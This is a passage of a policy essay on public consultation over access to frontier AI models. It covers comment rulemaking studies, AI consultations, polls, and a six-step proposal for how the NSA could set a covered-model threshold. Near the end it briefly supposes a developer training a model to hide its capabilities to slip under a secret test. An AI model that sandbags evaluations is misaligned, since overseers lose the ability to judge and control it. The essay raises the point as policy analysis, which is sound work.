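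People can speak up without being invited, and this may sometimes work, though a hospital's only computer technician could not expect the same attention as a large group of experts. Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 sixteen days after more than 80 cybersecurity experts wrote to ask him to. He had also obtained commitments from Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

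The Commerce Department can act more openly than it did in June. According to Lau and colleagues, it issued an interim rule on 16 November about Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Everyone affected can read the text of a rule, unlike that of a private letter.

### What agencies do with comments

Notice and comment is the main American procedure for consulting the public on a regulation. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not expressly require them to reply. Courts added that duty, and the Supreme Court described it as part of the procedure in *Mortgage Bankers* (2015). A court may therefore strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. The agency does not have to accept the objection or decide by counting the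 comments on each side.

The duty makes officials think about alternatives, and it treats people who lose as entitled to an explanation. But Levin also reports the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg's view that the procedure cannot give citizens an equal say, because officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants.

An influential study, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), supports Weinberg. It examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

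Researchers can now use language models to read far more comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies over ten years. When agencies replied to a comment, they agreed with it 25% of the time, partly agreed 11% of the time and disagreed 35% of the time. The researchers also matched comments to provisions that had changed between the proposal and the final rule. Agencies had taken up the wording of 11% of the comments on modified provisions and 26% of those on new ones, though they may have been planning some of these changes anyway.

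Other results are less encouraging. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Love's study of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examines individual requirements in Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that five or more people had commented on, compared with 52% of the rest. Within any one rule, the difference was smaller and could have been chance, and most of the requirements the agency revised had received no comments. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because some groups are much better able to find and contest the provisions that affect them. The hospital's technician would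 have to learn that a proposed access rule existed, notice that one clause excluded organisations with shared logins, and write to the agency before the deadline.

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments from 40 AI consultations. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the fear that companies use comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, though it does not show whose evidence officials believed. The researchers also had to leave out more than 10,000 comments of under two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, so the study shows little about what ordinary people contributed.

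### Consultations on AI policy

The largest recent consultation was about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. From 6 February to 15 March 2025 the White House asked which actions the plan should include, and in April it published 10,068 responses. Officials said the volume reflected Americans' deep interest in AI (White House, 2025).

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the responses with a language model and corrected some of the results by hand. They set aside 485 responses, such as "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", as too vague or off-topic. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else, mostly individuals.

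IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from a privacy professionals' association, found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded were worried about AI companies' use of copyrighted work. The plan, a purely advisory document published that July, promised investment in data centres and energy, which many organisations had requested, but did not mention copyright. The White House had no duty to explain the omission because it had asked for information and had not proposed a regulation.

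Some companies commented on who should be able to use powerful models, although the request did not ask about this. Meta opposed export controls on open weights, while Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the spread of powerful models outside allied countries. People who had not followed that dispute would probably not have known to comment on it.

An earlier consultation dealt with access directly. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comment on the risks and benefits of letting developers publish the weights of powerful models. It received more than 300 comments, and in July it recommended monitoring the risks without restricting publication for now. Its report discussed the arguments in the comments, but the recommendations were not binding.

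Governments can also respond to comments on their proposals when no law requires it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) appeared in draft that March and received over 60 responses from experts, with universities, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The respondents were not the general public, but the final report summarised their criticisms and explained what had changed as a result.

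Who responds to a public consultation depends heavily on how the government runs it. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and finds that individuals made up 74% of respondents in one, 36% in Australia and just over 1% in the third. It attributes the differences partly to outreach and consultation design.

### Public input run by developers

Developers have run their own experiments in public participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a test model on the results and called the method Collective Constitutional AI. The exercise covered how a model should behave, not who should have access to it, and Anthropic was not bound by the results. It later adopted one of the principles, about respect for disability rights, for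 its Claude 3 models.

That year OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The teams' questions were again about behaviour, such as how a chatbot should discuss public figures. OpenAI said at the start that the experiments were not meant to bind it, at least for now.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

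OpenAI was fairly frank about the limits of the consultation. Everyone had to read English, OpenAI had chosen the requests in advance, and it did not ask participants whether its final changes reflected what they had meant. OpenAI consulted them and gave them a general answer, but kept the power to decide. It did not ask them whether a freelance security tester should be able to get Daybreak Red, though it easily could have.

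In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, 746 people helped divide an imaginary budget among four AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI model that made the decision. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Sending an agent came second, with satisfaction 68% of the way from the single-model method to joining the discussion. Participants were not asked about access to AI models.

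### Opinion polls and the November elections

Poll answers about who should control AI vary with the question. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,000 likely Georgia voters, taken from 7 to 15 October. Nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, said the US government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves.

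In May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found a much more even split among 1,002 registered voters nationwide. Asked who should have a great deal of responsibility for AI, 54% named the technology industry, 51% the federal government and 39% state governments. Respondents could name more than one, whereas the Georgia question presented government and companies as alternatives, which probably explains much of the difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, also found that people wanted companies and government to manage AI together.

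Some people may trust neither of them. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries in which majorities wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the United Kingdom. But the interviews took place in spring 2024, long before any government had shut down a model.

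These questions were all about regulation in general. A voter can want more regulation and still object to officials secretly choosing 100 companies to get a model first.

The November elections are even harder to interpret. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities opposed having a data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of these were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

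These votes gave people a share in decisions about data centres, but nobody outside government and the companies had a share in decisions about any frontier model. Talking Points Memo describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people who explained their opposition to data centres mentioned the environment most often. Only 13% of respondents expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

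### Technical, secret and urgent decisions

Deciding who should wait for access to a model is only partly a technical question, and people outside the laboratories know things that officials need. A hospital technician knows that installing a patch on a scanner takes six weeks because the manufacturer has to approve it, which affects how long a head start defenders need. Spangher and colleagues estimate that about 30% of commenters on federal rules bring specialised knowledge. To meet the objection that most people can't judge whether a model is dangerous, officials could leave the tests to specialists and ask for comments on public criteria written in ordinary language.

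Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because nobody can comment usefully on a document they cannot read. A public advocate with a security clearance could read it on the public's behalf. Since 2015, the American court that approves intelligence surveillance has had a group of outside lawyers it can call on when a case raises a new or important legal question. Britain has used special advocates since 1997 to argue for people in immigration cases that involve secret evidence. Once these advocates have seen the evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent. An advocate on access rules would face a similar restriction, so she should collect evidence from hospitals and researchers before she reads the secret material.

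Anthis and colleagues suggest another possibility, in which AI agents represent people in discussions of information that governments cannot share. This would let many more people take part, but it is too early to rely on it. In their simulations, an agent had more influence if its user told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on four other models. Spangher and colleagues found that, among commenters on federal rules, most of the models they tested sided most with government commenters and least with labour unions. A citizen might also reasonably object to Claude representing them in a discussion about whether to restrict it.

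When a decision cannot wait for public consultation, agencies can already issue an interim final rule, which takes effect without a prior proposal and is opened to comments afterwards. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 116 major interim final rules issued between 2013 and 2025. Agencies asked for comments on 99% of them and received some on 94%. In a 2012 review, GAO had found that agencies asked for comments on only 63% of major rules issued without a proposal, but that they often amended or finalised rules in response to the comments they received.

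Export officials have also taken public comments on rules they had already issued. The Commerce Department's October 2022 limits on chip sales took effect before the comment period ended, and the department answered many of the comments when it revised the limits a year later. Commerce asked for comments on the AI Diffusion Rule too, but announced two days before they were due that it would rescind the rule.

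Within a few days of sending a letter like the one on Fable 5, the department could similarly publish the restriction and its main reasons, and ask users how it affected them. The June order ended after 18 days, so most comments would have come too late to shorten it, but they could still have helped officials decide when to use the power again.

### Capture by organised groups

The evidence on business influence gives good reason to worry that a comment period would mainly help Anthropic, OpenAI and their largest customers. Sending more comments is a poor remedy. In 2017 a Federal Communications Commission proposal on internet regulation drew some 25 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Even genuine campaigns achieve less than their size suggests. *Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns aimed at agencies, finds that coalitions succeed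 more when they mobilise more members of Congress, and that those members side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change rules more readily for coalitions that include different kinds of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Rural hospitals, university laboratories and small software firms might therefore have more influence with one joint comment than with hundreds of separate ones.

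A citizens' panel deals with the problem more directly, because organisers choose its members by lot, so lobbyists cannot volunteer. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system of such panels since 2019, and its parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. Lobbyists can still try to influence which experts the panel hears, so the choice of experts also needs to be public and balanced.

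### Setting the threshold for a covered model

Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult several other officials before deciding which models count as covered frontier models, but nobody outside government. IAPS, a think tank, noted that the order leaves open how the government will make this decision. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that classified criteria escape the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. But the order does not forbid the NSA to consult people, and it could do so in six steps:

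1. The NSA separates a public criterion from the classified test. The draft criterion might cover any model that lets someone without security training break into software that hospitals, banks or utilities commonly use. The tasks in the test and the passing score stay secret.
2. It publishes the criterion and takes comments for 30 days on specific questions, such as whether to cover a model that can find flaws but not exploit them.
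3. During that month, 40 people chosen by lot hear from developers, hospitals and security researchers. They advise on how much delay for ordinary users is acceptable in return for lower risk.
4. An advocate with a security clearance reads the comments and the panel's advice, and then the test. If the criterion mentions hospitals but the test uses only industrial machinery, she can object.
5. Within another 30 days, the director publishes the final criterion with a reply to the main comments and to each of the panel's recommendations. The advocate's classified objections go to the intelligence committees in Congress, with the director's answers.
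6. The NSA can change the test at any time. It can also change the criterion immediately in an emergency, but that change lapses after 90 days unless it has taken comments.

Suppose an association of rural hospitals argues that models that only find software flaws should be exempt, because its members have few staff and need the help. A security firm replies that an attacker could have a second model turn the flaw into an exploit. The panel supports the hospitals by 26 votes to 14. The director can still apply the rules to these models, but must explain why. The reason might be that, in tests, a free open-weight model could write most of the exploits. The hospitals could then ask independent researchers to check that claim and use the results at the next review.

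To stay just below this criterion, a developer would have to do what the government wants and make a model that does not help a novice break into a hospital. The developer might instead train the model to hide its ability, but the test would still be secret.

The process would take at least two months after the NSA had written a draft, but the June order allowed only 60 days for everything. The NSA could have met that deadline with a temporary threshold and replaced it in the autumn. The larger weakness is that the director could give an empty reply or stop consulting people altogether, and the people affected would probably be unable to challenge this in court. Congress could legally require the director to reply and let a court check that the director had done so.
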